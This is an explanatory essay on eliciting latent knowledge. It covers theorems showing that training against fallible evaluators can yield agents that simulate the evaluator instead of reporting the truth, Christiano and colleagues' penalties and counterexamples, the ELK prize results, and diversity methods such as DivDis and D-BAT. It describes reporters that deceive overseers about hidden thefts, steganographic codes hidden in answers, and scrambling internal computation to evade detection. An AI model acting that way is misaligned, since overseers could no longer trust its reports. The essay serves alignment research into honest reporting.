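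A training strategy consists of a reward that depends only on what the developers can observe, a way of collecting data, and an algorithm that turns an initial agent and the data into a trained agent. The developers want the trained agent to be honest, meaning that it always gives the answer it considers most probable, and robustly capable, meaning that it follows an optimal policy under every change in the probabilities of the environment. Suppose someone checks the system's answers about wind against a second weather station, and the wind gauge at the first station jams and always shows "no wind". A robustly capable agent that learns of the fault stops repeating the gauge's reading and estimates the wind from the other measurements.

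### Three theorems

By Theorem 4.1, honesty and truthfulness coincide for a capable enough agent that is in a position to guess correctly, meaning that its observations single out one value of *Y* and that this value is almost certainly right.

Friedl and colleagues use football referees to show how either condition can fail. One referee lacks information because the linesmen he relies on are wrong 1% of the time, and when they make a mistake he honestly gives a wrong decision. Another has perfect linesmen but lacks an accurate model of his situation. He believes they have taken bribes, so he overrules a correct call.

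The proof relies on an earlier result by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt. If an agent's expected reward is always within a small amount δ of the best possible, whatever the distribution, then the probabilities in its model of the world differ from the true ones by at most an amount proportional to δ. When the observations determine *Y*, the true probability of the right value is 1, so the agent assigns it a probability of at least 1 − *C*δ for some constant *C*. If this bound exceeds one half, the right value is the agent's best guess.

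The earlier result holds for almost all diagrams with one decision and one utility node, provided that the best policy depends on the probabilities of the chance variables and the decision affects the reward directly, not by changing something else in the world first. Theorem 4.1 therefore has the same restrictions.

The theorem suggests that if developers reward true answers, a capable agent does best by stating what it believes. Similarly, a referee who earns a bonus for every call that an infallible video review confirms should always give his honest opinion. But developers are not infallible, so the other two theorems add an evaluator *E* to the diagram. The evaluator forms its own best guess about *Y* from what it can observe, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for matching that guess and 0 otherwise. An agent that always gives the evaluator's best guess is called an evaluation simulator.

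Under Theorem 5.1, if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator and therefore dishonest, subject to the same restrictions as Theorem 4.1. Mistakes are learnable if, on some training distribution, the agent's best guess about the evaluator's verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. The reward depends on matching the evaluator, so the optimal answer in such a case is the evaluator's mistake, and a robustly capable agent gives the optimal answer. The ten glass copies meet the definition, because a system that recognises the trick and understands its trainers will expect them to write "safe". Random errors in 1% of labels don't, because the right verdict is still the most likely one for every clip.

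Theorem 5.2 is the impossibility result, and it covers the case where all the labels are right. It has three conditions:

- The reward follows the evaluator's best guess.
- The evaluator makes no mistakes on the training distributions but does make some on another distribution.
- The training strategy is indifferent between all agents that are robustly capable on the training distributions.

The strategy may then produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

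This follows from Lemma 1, which concerns training environments that are ambiguous between two objectives, *U* and *Ũ*, meaning that the same policies are optimal for both in training. Suppose that on some new distribution every policy that is optimal for *Ũ* does very badly by *U*. An agent that pursues *Ũ* optimally everywhere is also optimal for *U* in training, so it counts as robustly capable there, and a strategy that may return any robustly capable agent may return this one. On the new distribution the agent still pursues *Ũ* competently and so does very badly by *U*, which Friedl and colleagues call goal misgeneralisation.

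To get from Lemma 1 to Theorem 5.2, let *U* reward the most probable value of *Y* and let *Ũ* reward agreement with *E*. As long as the evaluator makes no mistakes, the two objectives favour the same answers. On a distribution containing only hidden thefts, an honest agent that has worked out what happened earns 1 per clip under *U*, and the simulator earns 0. Training could therefore produce the simulator. This argument only requires such an agent to exist, so Theorem 5.2 doesn't depend on Richens and Everitt's result or its restrictions.

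### How far the impossibility reaches

The two results about evaluators differ in strength. If evaluators make learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest. If their labels are perfect, training might still produce a dishonest agent, but the theorem gives no probability, so it could apply even to a method that produced an honest reporter in 999 of 1,000 runs. Friedl and colleagues set out to show that no strategy of this kind gives certainty. That is the right standard for the worst-case problem, but it is little help in predicting the result of an ordinary training run.

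Theorem 5.2 relies mainly on the definition of indifference. A strategy is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may output either one. Once the simulator is among the agents it may output, the conclusion follows immediately. The theorem adds a proof that correct labels never remove the simulator from that set, as long as the evaluator can still be wrong somewhere outside the training data. Adding the operator's clips enlarges the region where the labels are right, but the theorem still applies outside that region.

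The definition refers to what the developers know, so a strategy can stop being indifferent without any change to the labels or training code. For example, if the developers discovered that gradient descent reliably produces one kind of reporter when several fit equally well, the theorem would no longer apply to their strategy. They could also select reporters by inspecting how each one computes its answers. The paper's abstract restricts the result to feedback-based strategies that depend "only on agent behaviour", which excludes methods that use evidence from inside the model.

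Robust capability is an idealisation as well. It requires an optimal policy on every relevant distribution, and real training falls well short of that. A network with limited capacity or training time might never learn the ten glass copies as a special case, so it might answer them correctly despite the labels. Theorem 5.1 doesn't rule this out, because such a network isn't robustly capable.

Friedl and colleagues make the trainers' job easier in three ways. They set aside ontology mismatch, suppose that every question clearly refers to one variable, and give the evaluator a correct model of the world, an assumption they call overly optimistic. The result is more worrying because the trainers still can't rule out the simulator, even with this help.

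A better reward scheme wouldn't get around the theorem either. Some economic mechanisms make honesty the best strategy. In a Vickrey auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so bidders do best by bidding what the object is worth to them. But this depends on bidders already having fixed goals and on the auctioneer handing over the object. Trainers who elicit latent knowledge are shaping the agent's goals, and they need honest answers later, when no reward depends on those answers.

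Christiano and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in 2021, after their three labelling strategies failed. Many reporters would fit any labels the researchers could collect, so they thought they had to judge a reporter by its parameters and the computation it performs as well as by its answers.

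## Does training favour the honest reporter?

If correct labels fit both reporters equally well, the inductive bias of the learning method determines which one training produces. Christiano and colleagues see some reason to hope that this bias favours the honest reporter. The predictor has already computed what happens in the vault in order to forecast the footage, so the easiest way to answer a question may be to read the answer from the predictor's internal state. The human-simulating reporter has to contain and run a whole model of how a person reasons about diamonds, thieves and cameras.

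The worry arises because the human model stays the same size whatever the predictor, while the translation may have to grow with the predictor. So translating may well be easier than simulating a person when the predictor is small, but harder when it is large enough.

Trainers can try to strengthen a helpful bias with a regulariser, a penalty on something other than wrong answers. Training then minimises

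total loss = answer loss + λ × penalty

where λ sets how much the penalty counts. If both reporters answer every training question correctly, their answer losses are equal and the one with the lower penalty has the lower total. The trainers therefore need a penalty that is always lower for the direct reporter. For every penalty they tried, Christiano and colleagues could describe a world in which some bad reporter plausibly gets the lower total.

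### Complexity

Several standard techniques favour simple rules. Weight decay, for example, penalises the sum of the squares of a network's parameters. A direct reporter should incur a smaller penalty than a human-simulating reporter because it only has to specify how the predictor represents each human concept, whereas the human-simulating reporter has to specify the concepts and all the relations between them.

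The trainers could widen this gap by training a separate reporter for one narrow question, such as which places contain diamonds. The direct reporter would then need only a few definitions, while its rival would still need most of the human model. The trainers might also use a trustworthy narrow reporter to help train a general one, by requiring the general one to agree with it.

But the definitions can get very long. Suppose the predictor represents the world as physics and the reporter has to count the people in a room. If the predictor represents solid bodies, the definition of a person may be fairly short. It gets longer if the predictor represents molecules, and longer again for atoms or fields, while the human model doesn't change.

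In the Game of Life example, the direct reporter has to store the pattern of cells for each object humans recognise, so its description grows in proportion to the size of the patterns. The human-simulating reporter stores the rules by which humans expect those objects to behave, which grow more slowly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are ten kinds of object and each cell takes one unit to describe. If each pattern has 100 cells, the patterns take 1,000 units and the human rules might take 10,000. If each pattern has 10,000 cells, the patterns take 100,000 units and the human rules might take only 20,000, so the penalty now favours the human-simulating reporter.

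Christiano and colleagues admit that the physics example isn't realistic and couldn't go on forever, since the physical world is only finitely complex. But in 2021 they thought it plausible that translation was already quite complex for existing networks.

Simulating a person may also be easier than these comparisons suggest. A predictor that forecasts footage of people needs a good model of human behaviour, and the reporter could reuse that model instead of building its own. Preventing this reuse wouldn't be enough, because a reporter that models humans from scratch can still be simpler than one that translates if the predictor is large enough.

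### Computation

Trainers could instead penalise the time a reporter takes to answer. The human-simulating reporter has to run inference in the human's Bayes net even for a single question, while the direct reporter can look up what the predictor has already inferred. But a large predictor again makes looking things up slower. If it has 10<sup>13</sup> nodes, almost any answer may depend on very many of them, and reading them all takes time even if each one needs little work.

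This time, however, the amount of computation the rival needs may grow as well, because inference can be extremely hard. The direct reporter reuses inference that the predictor had to do anyway, and the computation this avoids may increase as predictors get bigger.

Whether training favours the honest reporter depends on the training questions. If the labelled clips need only easy inference, the human-simulating reporter needs a fixed amount of computation, and it becomes faster than the honest reporter once the predictor is large enough. Harder clips help only if the predictor has inferred what happens in them. The trainers need clips whose outcome is hard to infer from the footage but easy to read off the predictor, and they must also know the outcome themselves.

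Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out a clever data set of this kind, and they considered the speed penalty more promising than the complexity penalty. They would also settle for less than an honest reporter. If the fastest reporter used direct translation somewhere inside, alongside shortcuts, trainers might be able to extract the translation and throw away the shortcuts.

### Dependence on the forecast video

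The predictor infers what will happen in the room before it computes its forecast of the video. A reporter shouldn't need that forecast to report where the diamond is, so trainers could penalise a reporter for all the computation that went into the activations it reads. They would also have to penalise the reporter's own computation. Otherwise it could read only the predictor's inputs and redo the rest of the computation without penalty.

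Suppose a robber puts a screen showing a fake picture in front of the camera and takes the diamond. Much later, the screen rips. The direct reporter can answer "stolen" as soon as the predictor has inferred the theft. The human-simulating reporter needs the later part of the predictor's forecast, because a human's conclusion depends on whether the rip is visible.

The human's belief sometimes becomes predictable before the truth does. A very competent robber might first make the camera show a safe diamond whatever happens, then steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. At the moment of tampering, it is still uncertain whether the theft will happen, but already certain that no human will believe it did. A reporter can save computation by answering "safe" as soon as it can establish either that the diamond will be safe or that humans will think so. If this shortcut ever saves time on the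 training clips, the penalty favours it, and the reporter will then miss the theft.

### Working with too many predictors

A direct reporter is specific to one predictor. For example, it might determine whether there is a diamond in the room by checking if node 38 equals node 187, which would give meaningless answers for a predictor that used those nodes for something else. A human-simulating reporter needs only the nodes that represent the video, so it works with any predictor that represents video in the same way. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest penalising a reporter for working with many different predictors. To estimate how many it works with, they would search during training for the simplest alternative predictor with which the reporter's answers still look plausible to a human.

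A bad reporter can get around this by memorising what its predictor looks like. It spot-checks the predictor before each answer, outputs nonsense if the predictor is unfamiliar, and otherwise simulates a human, so it works with exactly one predictor.

This trick costs parameters, and a rough calculation shows when the cost matters. Let *P*, *T* and *H* be the number of parameters needed to describe the predictor, the direct reporter and the human-simulating reporter. A correct dictionary also contains information about the predictor, so suppose it shortens the predictor's description by *S*. If the trainers penalise the size of the reporter plus whatever part of the predictor the reporter leaves unexplained, the totals are:

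- direct reporter: *T* + *P* − *S*
- human-simulating reporter: *H* + *P*
- memorising reporter: (*H* + *P*) + *P* − *P* = *H* + *P*

The direct reporter wins if *T* − *S* is less than *H*. Suppose *P* is 5,000, *T* is 1,000, *H* is 100 and *S* is 950. The direct reporter's total is then 5,050, against 5,100 for each of the others. But a dictionary can't save more than the whole description of the predictor, so *S* can't exceed *P*. If the predictor applies a few physical laws to an enormous number of atoms, *P* might be only 50 while *T* is still 1,000. The direct reporter's total is then at least 1,000, against 150 for each of the others.

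However, a predictor needs more than physical laws. It also has to represent the starting conditions, including what the people in the room are like, and no short description covers those. Christiano and colleagues still expect the penalty to fail, but they don't consider the question completely settled. They also discuss penalising answers that are inconsistent across different clips.

### The 2022 prize

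The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* then offered outsiders between $5,000 and $50,000 for a strategy that could handle all the counterexamples found so far. It summarised the counterexamples as nine features of a difficult world. In that world, for example, translation can be arbitrarily complex and slow, the human's model is simpler than the predictor's, and after some kinds of tampering no further action would reveal that anything is wrong. Entrants could also argue that some of these features were impossible or inconsistent with each other.

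The Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that the judges evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people in the first round and awarded $70,000. The Center's *ELK prize results* gives the final figures: 197 proposals, 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000. Nobody received the $50,000 prize. A proposal won a prize if the judges needed a new counterexample to defeat it, so even the winning entries did not solve the problem. Most submissions explored approaches that the organisers had already considered.

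### The random-seed reporter

One group of proposals started from two clips with identical footage. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other someone has hacked the camera and taken the diamond. Only the direct reporter answers differently for the two clips, which suggests rewarding reporters whose answers are hard to predict, or whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes.

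A reporter can earn this reward without translating anything. It works out which worlds a human would consider consistent with the footage, and how probable the human would think each one. Then it picks one of these worlds at random, using the predictor's internal state as the random seed, and answers every question as if that world were real.

Suppose the question is where an off-camera guard is standing, and a human would consider four places equally likely. A random-seed reporter could turn the predictor's activations into one large whole number, divide it by four and use the remainder to choose a place. Suppose also that the guard actually stands by the door 70% of the time and in each of the other places 10% of the time. If we measure variety by entropy, the direct reporter's answers have about 1.36 bits per clip. If the remainders come out evenly, the random-seed reporter's answers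 have 2 bits, the maximum for four options, so it earns the larger reward. It would also do well on a test of sensitivity, since a tiny change in the activations can change the remainder.

Training on the labels doesn't penalise this reporter. On easy clips, where the trainers are sure what happened, nearly every world it might pick gives the right answer, and the trainers don't label questions they are unsure about. On a hidden theft like the one in the first section, where a human would put the probability of theft at about 0.1%, it answers "safe" about 999 times in 1,000. The seed adds very little computation, so if simulating a human is much simpler and faster than translating, this reporter is too.

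The organisers had already listed a counterexample of this kind, so the best proposals in the group received honourable mentions. The best proposals in another group also received honourable mentions. That group tried to detect a reporter that contains a model of human reasoning by testing whether a second AI could predict human behaviour from the reporter's activations. A reporter could evade that test by scrambling its internal computation so that the second AI can't use it.

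### Answers that another AI can use

The largest group of prizewinners tried to reward useful answers rather than variable ones. In most of these proposals, a second AI sees the reporter's answers and tries to guess the predictor's activations, and the reporter gets more reward when the guesses are good. Knowing the guard's position would help the second AI guess. An arbitrary remainder also contains information about the activations, but an AI with limited computing power may not be able to recover it.

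However, the reporter and the second AI could settle on a code. "The diamond is safe" and "It's safe" mean the same to a human, but the choice between them can carry one bit. Twenty such answers can distinguish about a million messages. Hiding information in innocent-looking text is called steganography. *elk sub note taking in internal rollouts*, an entry in this group, agreed that it was the biggest flaw in the idea.

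Trainers could allow only "yes" and "no", and check that the answers are consistent with each other. The reporter could still put its code into its answers about facts that the footage leaves open. In an extreme case, it could use questions about the dark side of the moon, since those answers have no bearing on anything else the trainers ask. Trainers can drop questions that have nothing to do with the vault, but if tampering is possible at all, the footage always leaves some relevant facts open, including whether anyone has tampered with the camera. The reward could therefore lead the reporter to use its answer to that question as part of the code.

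The counterexample assumes that a reporter could do this efficiently while staying consistent. The Alignment Research Center considered that a substantial extra assumption, so it gave prizes to proposals that only this counterexample could defeat.

Making the answers useful to a human instead of an AI doesn't help. A person who forecasts the rest of the video with their own model does better with answers that fit that model, and those are the answers the human-simulating reporter gives.

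### Other winning ideas

Sam Marks, who received $20,000 in the first round, proposed that a reporter's answers should change only a little when the world changes only a little. For example, a robber might put up the fake screen in 1 second during the first theft, 0.5 seconds during the second, 0.25 during the third, and so on. On the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames of the video. The direct reporter gives nearly the same answers for the ninth and tenth attempts, while the rival reporter switches from "stolen" to "safe".

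Using this in training requires a measure of how much the world has changed. The distance between the predictor's activations is the obvious choice, but it could fail if the predictor stores its beliefs as sentences. A small change to the activations, such as inserting the word "not", could then reverse what they represent, so an honest translation would also have to change abruptly.

Abram Demski's entry would test a reporter by intervening on the predictor. Trainers pick a question, find the smallest change to the predictor's state that makes the reporter answer it differently, and rerun the later computation. A human then judges whether the reporter's other answers are plausible given the changed one. A bad reporter could treat any change to one fixed part of the predictor's state as a coded description of the imagined situation, then simulate a human reasoning about that situation. Writing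 such a description there might be a smaller change than a realistic intervention. If so, the search would choose it, and the answers would look plausible.

Three winning entries relied on the reporter's training history. The trainers start with a predictor simple enough that translating it is easier than simulating a person, then improve it in small steps and update the reporter each time. Making a small correction to an honest reporter should be easier than replacing it with a simulation of a person. Machine learning researchers commonly hope, by the same intuition, that a system trained to be honest early will stay honest because small updates are enough to keep it so.

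This could fail if the predictor acquires a new way of representing the world. In the Game of Life, it might begin by tracking single cells and later start to track whole moving objects, at first giving the new method only a little weight in its forecasts. An honest reporter would need a second, complete translation for the new representation as soon as it appeared. Adding a human simulation for that part could be much simpler. The resulting reporter would translate some of the predictor's knowledge and simulate a human for the rest.

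### What is left to experiment

None of these penalties guarantees an honest reporter, but the counterexamples don't show that training usually produces a dishonest one. Most assume that simulating a human is simpler or faster than translating, and according to the contest rules, such situations "may or may not come up in practice". Where translating is easier, the same reasoning favours the direct reporter. Experiments are the only way to find out which case applies to a particular network.

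The answer may depend on the size of the network. Christiano and colleagues suggest, as a caricature, that a method which works for tidy Bayes nets of up to 10<sup>9</sup> parameters might keep working for a messy network of up to 10<sup>12</sup>, because most of that network's parameters wouldn't belong to a single model of the world. An honest reporter on a small predictor is therefore weak evidence about a much larger one. Better evidence would come from training reporters on increasingly large predictors and checking whether their answers to disputed cases get worse. The checks would need to cover many kinds of knowledge, because a mixed reporter could do well on average and still miss a whole class of thefts.

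Christiano and colleagues would, if they had to protect a real vault at short notice, train many reporters with different penalties and data, and distrust any plan for which even one reported tampering. They argue that a reporter that fits the labels but later fails is most likely answering as a human would, so an alarming answer that no human would have given deserves attention even if every other reporter disagrees. They warn that this argument no longer holds if the trainers reward reporters for raising alarms or for differing from one another.

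## Can predictors trained to disagree include the honest one?

Distrusting a plan whenever any of many reporters reports tampering helps only if at least one of them is honest. But reporters trained the same way may all learn the same rule. In *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this with images made of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing, and an animal or vehicle. In the training data, any one of the four was enough to predict the label. They trained 32 ordinary networks in each of five runs. Every network used only the handwritten digit, the simplest of the four, and did no better than chance when only another picture predicted the label.

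Diversity methods are meant to prevent this by training several models to fit the labelled data and to disagree with each other, usually on unlabelled data. The trainers don't have to understand the unlabelled examples, so they could use the 200 hard clips.

### Several heads on one network

Lee and colleagues call their method DivDis, short for "diversify and disambiguate". In their running example, the labelled photographs show cows on grass and camels on sand, so a classifier can fit them by recognising either the animal or the background. If the unlabelled photographs also include cows on sand and camels on grass, the two rules give different answers on these, and DivDis uses such cases to find both rules.

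DivDis trains one network with several heads, which are output layers that share the rest of the network. In the vault, each head would be a reporter. Training minimises

total loss = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *fit<sub>i</sub>* + λ<sub>1</sub> Σ<sub>*i*≠*j*</sub> *I<sub>ij</sub>* + λ<sub>2</sub> Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *share<sub>i</sub>*

- *fit<sub>i</sub>* measures how badly head *i* predicts the labels of the labelled data.
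- *I<sub>ij</sub>* is the mutual information between the answers of heads *i* and *j* on the unlabelled data.
- *share<sub>i</sub>* measures how far the head's proportions of each answer on the unlabelled data are from proportions that the trainers choose in advance.

The weights λ<sub>1</sub> and λ<sub>2</sub> set how much the second and third terms count.

Mutual information measures how much one head's answer reveals about the other's. If *p*(*y<sub>i</sub>*, *y<sub>j</sub>*) is the share of examples on which head *i* answers *y<sub>i</sub>* and head *j* answers *y<sub>j</sub>*, then

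*I<sub>ij</sub>* = Σ *p*(*y<sub>i</sub>*, *y<sub>j</sub>*) ln [ *p*(*y<sub>i</sub>*, *y<sub>j</sub>*) / (*p*(*y<sub>i</sub>*) *p*(*y<sub>j</sub>*)) ]

where the sum runs over all pairs of answers. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The mutual information is zero exactly when the two heads' answers are statistically independent.

Suppose there are 50 unlabelled photographs of each combination of animal and background. The animal head and the background head agree on 100 of the 200, as expected by chance, so their mutual information is zero. If the penalty simply rewarded different answers, the best partner for the background head would be one that always gives the opposite answer, even though that head also relies on the background. The mutual information of such a pair is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, the highest possible value here, so DivDis rejects it.

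The third term stops a head from satisfying the second term by giving every unlabelled photograph the same answer. The trainers can base the target proportions of answers on the labelled data if they expect the unlabelled data to be similar. Lee and colleagues found that the exact choice of proportions didn't matter much on one image task.

After this first stage, someone has to choose one of the heads. In the example, one labeled photograph of a cow in the desert is enough to choose between them.

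### What a few labels achieved

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on data in which a misleading feature predicted every training label perfectly. In their version of the Waterbirds data set, every training image shows either a waterbird on water or a landbird on land. The unlabelled images also include the other combinations. The table shows accuracy on the worst group, such as waterbirds on land, because a model that relies on the background can still have good average accuracy.

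| Task | Misleading feature | Ordinary training | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | background | 7.0% | 82.4% |
| Mouth slightly open | lipstick | 57.0% | 85.6% |
| Attractive | smiling | 41.1% | 68.5% |
| Wavy hair | high cheekbones | 71.9% | 67.1% |
| Heavy make-up | big lips | 23.0% | 73.5% |
| Whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral to another | negation words | 22.8% | 71.5% |

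DivDis trained two heads and used 16 labels from the target data to choose between them. It did much better than ordinary training on five of the six tasks, but worse on the sixth, wavy hair.

Fewer labels were often enough. On the bird task and a task with photographs of faces, DivDis did better with 4 target labels than two other methods did with 128. On a task that paired handwritten zeros with cars and ones with trucks, a single label was enough to choose the head that recognised the vehicle, as long as the label was for an image on which the heads disagreed most. Labelling 32 randomly chosen images worked about as well.

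These labels help only because the heads have already learned different rules. When Lee and colleagues used labels to choose between two independently trained networks on the bird task, worst-group accuracy was 36.0%, barely above the 34.8% they got without choosing.

### Penalising agreement directly

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, developed a similar method called D-BAT at about the same time. It trains separate models one after another. The first learns in the ordinary way, and the second fits the same labels while paying a penalty for each unlabelled example on which it agrees with the first. For two answers, the penalty is

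−ln [ *p*<sub>1</sub>(safe) *p*<sub>2</sub>(stolen) + *p*<sub>1</sub>(stolen) *p*<sub>2</sub>(safe) ]

where *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the two models' probabilities. The expression in brackets is the probability that the models would disagree if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. If both are 99% confident that the diamond is safe, the penalty is 3.92. If one is 99% confident of "safe" and the other 99% confident of "stolen", it is only 0.02.

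Pagliardini and colleagues also tried training the models together, but this was unstable and could lose the simplest rule. They wanted to keep that rule because nobody knows in advance whether the simplest feature is the misleading one.

D-BAT provably finds the second rule in a simple case. Colour and shape both predict the label perfectly in training, the first model uses only colour, and colour and shape conflict in every unlabelled example. To disagree with the first model on all of these examples, the second must use shape. In an experiment with coloured handwritten digits, the better of two D-BAT models recognised 90.2% of digits whose colours were random, compared with 12.3% for an ordinary model. The researchers chose the better model using labelled validation images with random colours, so this success also depended on labels for disputed cases.

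Pagliardini and colleagues criticise mutual information as "theoretically the wrong measure" of diversity because it doesn't count two models with opposite answers as diverse. Lee and colleagues consider that an advantage, because a rule and its opposite use the same feature. The two groups tested their penalties on almost the same toy problem, but Pagliardini and colleagues used only unlabelled points on which the two intended rules conflict, while Lee and colleagues also included points on which the rules agree. Each group's penalty produced the right second rule on that group's own data.

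Teney and colleagues avoid the need for unlabelled data by comparing the models' input gradients, which show how a model's output would change if each part of its input changed slightly. Models whose gradients point in the same direction are sensitive to the same parts of the input, so the training loss penalises this alignment at every labelled example. The models still give the same answers on those examples, but their answers diverge on inputs further from them.

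An advantage of the gradient method for the vault is that nobody has to guess how often the reporters should disagree. The direct reporter and the human-simulating reporter should be sensitive to different activations of the predictor, even on easy clips. But networks often store the same information in several places, and as Pagliardini and colleagues point out, two models can have very different gradients while using identical information. When Lee and colleagues tested a two-model version of the method, it scored 33.4% on the worst group of birds, well below DivDis. With up to 96 models, the method did better than DivDis on the original four-picture images, but it found only the handwritten digits when Lee and colleagues doubled the image resolution.

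### The two reporters under the penalty

To see whether DivDis would find the two reporters in the vault, we can compute their mutual information on the 200 hard clips.

| | Human-simulating: safe | Human-simulating: stolen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct: safe | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| Direct: stolen | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

Dividing by 200 turns the counts into probabilities. The empty cell contributes nothing, and the other three give

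0.6 ln(0.6 / (0.6 × 0.8)) + 0.2 ln(0.2 / (0.4 × 0.8)) + 0.2 ln(0.2 / (0.4 × 0.2))

= 0.134 − 0.094 + 0.183 ≈ 0.22 nats

The reporters agree on 160 clips, so one's answer gives a good deal of information about the other's. In particular, whenever the human-simulating reporter answers "stolen", so does the direct reporter. A penalty that pushes mutual information towards zero is therefore lower for some other pair.

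For example, suppose the second head labels 60% of each kind of clip "safe": 72 of the 120 safe diamonds, 24 of the 40 visible thefts and 24 of the 40 hidden ones. That is 120 clips in total, the same as for the direct reporter, so the third term of the loss is the same for both. But the head's mutual information with the human-simulating reporter is zero. If it also fits the easy clips, its DivDis loss is lower than the direct reporter's, although it is right on only 104 of the 200 hard clips. Like the random-seed reporter, it benefits from varied answers without translating anything.

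The trainers could object that this head gets 24 visible thefts wrong, and that they can label visible thefts themselves. Suppose they move all 40 visible thefts into the labelled data and keep the other 160 clips as the unlabelled set. The human-simulating reporter answers "safe" on all 160 clips, and a constant answer has zero mutual information with any other head's answers. The penalty would then allow the direct reporter as a partner, but it would allow any other head equally.

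If the trainers somehow knew that a quarter of the 160 diamonds were gone, the term for the share of answers would help a little, because it would favour heads that output "stolen" 40 times. But there are about 10<sup>38</sup> ways to choose 40 clips out of 160, and the term does not favour any of these choices over the others.

D-BAT does no better on these 160 clips. If the first model is the human-simulating reporter and every answer has 99% confidence, the direct reporter disagrees with it on 40 clips and agrees on 120, for an average penalty of 2.95. A head that answers "stolen" on all 160 has an average penalty of 0.02. That head can also fit the easy clips if it can distinguish the stronger AI's clips and answers "stolen" only on those. Pagliardini and colleagues describe this as a general limit of their method, which fails if it is easier to tell the unlabelled data from the training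 data than to learn a different feature.

DivDis has an easier task with the cows and camels because the unlabelled photographs contain both kinds of conflict. The vault data includes hidden thefts, but no clips of a safe diamond that a person would believe was gone. Such a clip might have a screen in front of the camera showing an empty pedestal. With 50 of these, 50 hidden thefts, 50 visible thefts and 50 ordinary safe clips, the direct and human-simulating reporters would have zero mutual information. The vault's search selects plans whose footage looks good, so it wouldn't favour false thefts. A trusted operator could stage some, but the trainers still couldn't count the hidden thefts to get the proportions right.

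### Dependence on the data and the network

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, studied this dependence on the unlabelled data by measuring the share of unlabelled examples on which the misleading rule and the right one agree. They proved that, on a simple two-dimensional problem, D-BAT finds the right rule when this share is 0 and a version of DivDis finds it when the share is 0.5. This explains why each group had found that its own penalty worked better.

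They then varied the share in the images that pair digits with vehicles. D-BAT again did best at 0 and DivDis at 0.5, and accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points at other values. At 1 the two rules never disagree, so neither method can do better than guessing. In the clip example the share is 0.8, and it would be closer to 1 if hidden thefts were rare. A later method called ACE, which researchers have tested on measurement tampering, trains predictors to disagree on only some of the unlabelled cases.

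What the heads learn also depends on the network's inductive bias. Benoit and colleagues prove that for *n* unlabelled examples with two possible answers, there can be 2*n* − 1 rules such that every pair agrees on at most half of the examples and none is right on more than half. For the 200 hard clips, that would be 399 heads. Disagreement alone therefore can't ensure that the direct reporter is among the heads, and the network must also tend to learn sensible rules.

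In practice this tendency differed a lot between networks. Benoit and colleagues tried both methods with several architectures and several kinds of pretraining, the training a network has had before the task. On two standard image tasks, replacing the best network with the second best lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 points, and no network was best on both. They also built two sets of unlabelled images for one classification task. With the first, D-BAT reached 89.2% accuracy using a simple network and 56.7% using ResNet18, a standard image network. With the second, it reached 55.4% using the simple network and 77.0% using ResNet18.

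Adding heads didn't make up for a worse network. D-BAT's accuracy on the birds stayed at 57.1% when the number of heads rose from two to five, and DivDis did worse with many more heads. Benoit and colleagues assumed throughout that someone could always pick the best head, so choosing the wrong head didn't cause these failures.

Diversity methods still depend less on the inductive bias than penalties on complexity and computation do. Those penalties work only if the direct reporter ranks first among the rules that fit the data. Pagliardini and colleagues describe their method as looking for a good rule among the few simplest, so it might work even if the direct reporter ranks second or third. But a reporter that simulates a better-informed human, or one that reports whether the thing on camera would pass for the diamond, could rank second or third instead.

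### Larger data sets

*Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training images and 1,000 classes. Its versions of D-BAT and DivDis produced almost no diversity. On slightly corrupted images, five models trained with either method gave an average of 1.04 different answers per image, compared with 1.09 for five models that differed only in their random seeds. To save computation, the researchers trained only the last two layers and trained the models together, so the original D-BAT might have done better.

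Their own method needs no separate unlabelled set. It trains the models to disagree on hard training examples, meaning those where the models' combined prediction fits the label badly. To reduce computation, it compares only one random pair of models at each training step. In one version, five models gave five different answers per image, but they did so on ordinary test images as well as corrupted ones.

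Most of the gain in accuracy came from combining the models. On ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other renditions of familiar objects, the best of the five diverse models scored 45.3%, against 44.9% for the best of five ordinary ones. Averaging predictions within each group gave 48.7% for the diverse models and 46.3% for the ordinary ones. Averaging is little help in the vault, where the trainers need at least one reporter that is right about the hidden thefts, because several wrong reporters could outweigh it. Hard training examples don't help much either, because both reporters answer all 1,000 easy clips correctly, which leaves no hard clips on which to encourage disagreement.

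### Choosing a head without the right labels

If training did somehow produce both reporters as heads, DivDis would usually choose between them by active querying, or asking for labels on the examples where the heads' answers differ most. In the vault, those examples are the hidden thefts. The trainers would label them "safe", so DivDis would discard the direct reporter, just as a KWIK learner does.

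With correct labels, the choice would be easy. Lee and colleagues give a number of randomly chosen labels that is enough to find the best of *N* heads with probability at least 1 − δ:

*m* = 2 (ln 2*N* − ln δ) / Δ<sup>2</sup>

Here Δ is the difference in error rate between the best head and the next best. The direct reporter makes no errors on the hard clips and the human-simulating reporter is wrong on 20% of them, so Δ is 0.2. With two heads and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 220 labels, which is more than the number of clips. Far fewer would usually be enough, because 14 randomly chosen clips have about a 96% chance of including at least one hidden theft, and one correct label on a hidden theft is enough to tell the two reporters apart. But the trainers have no way to get that label.

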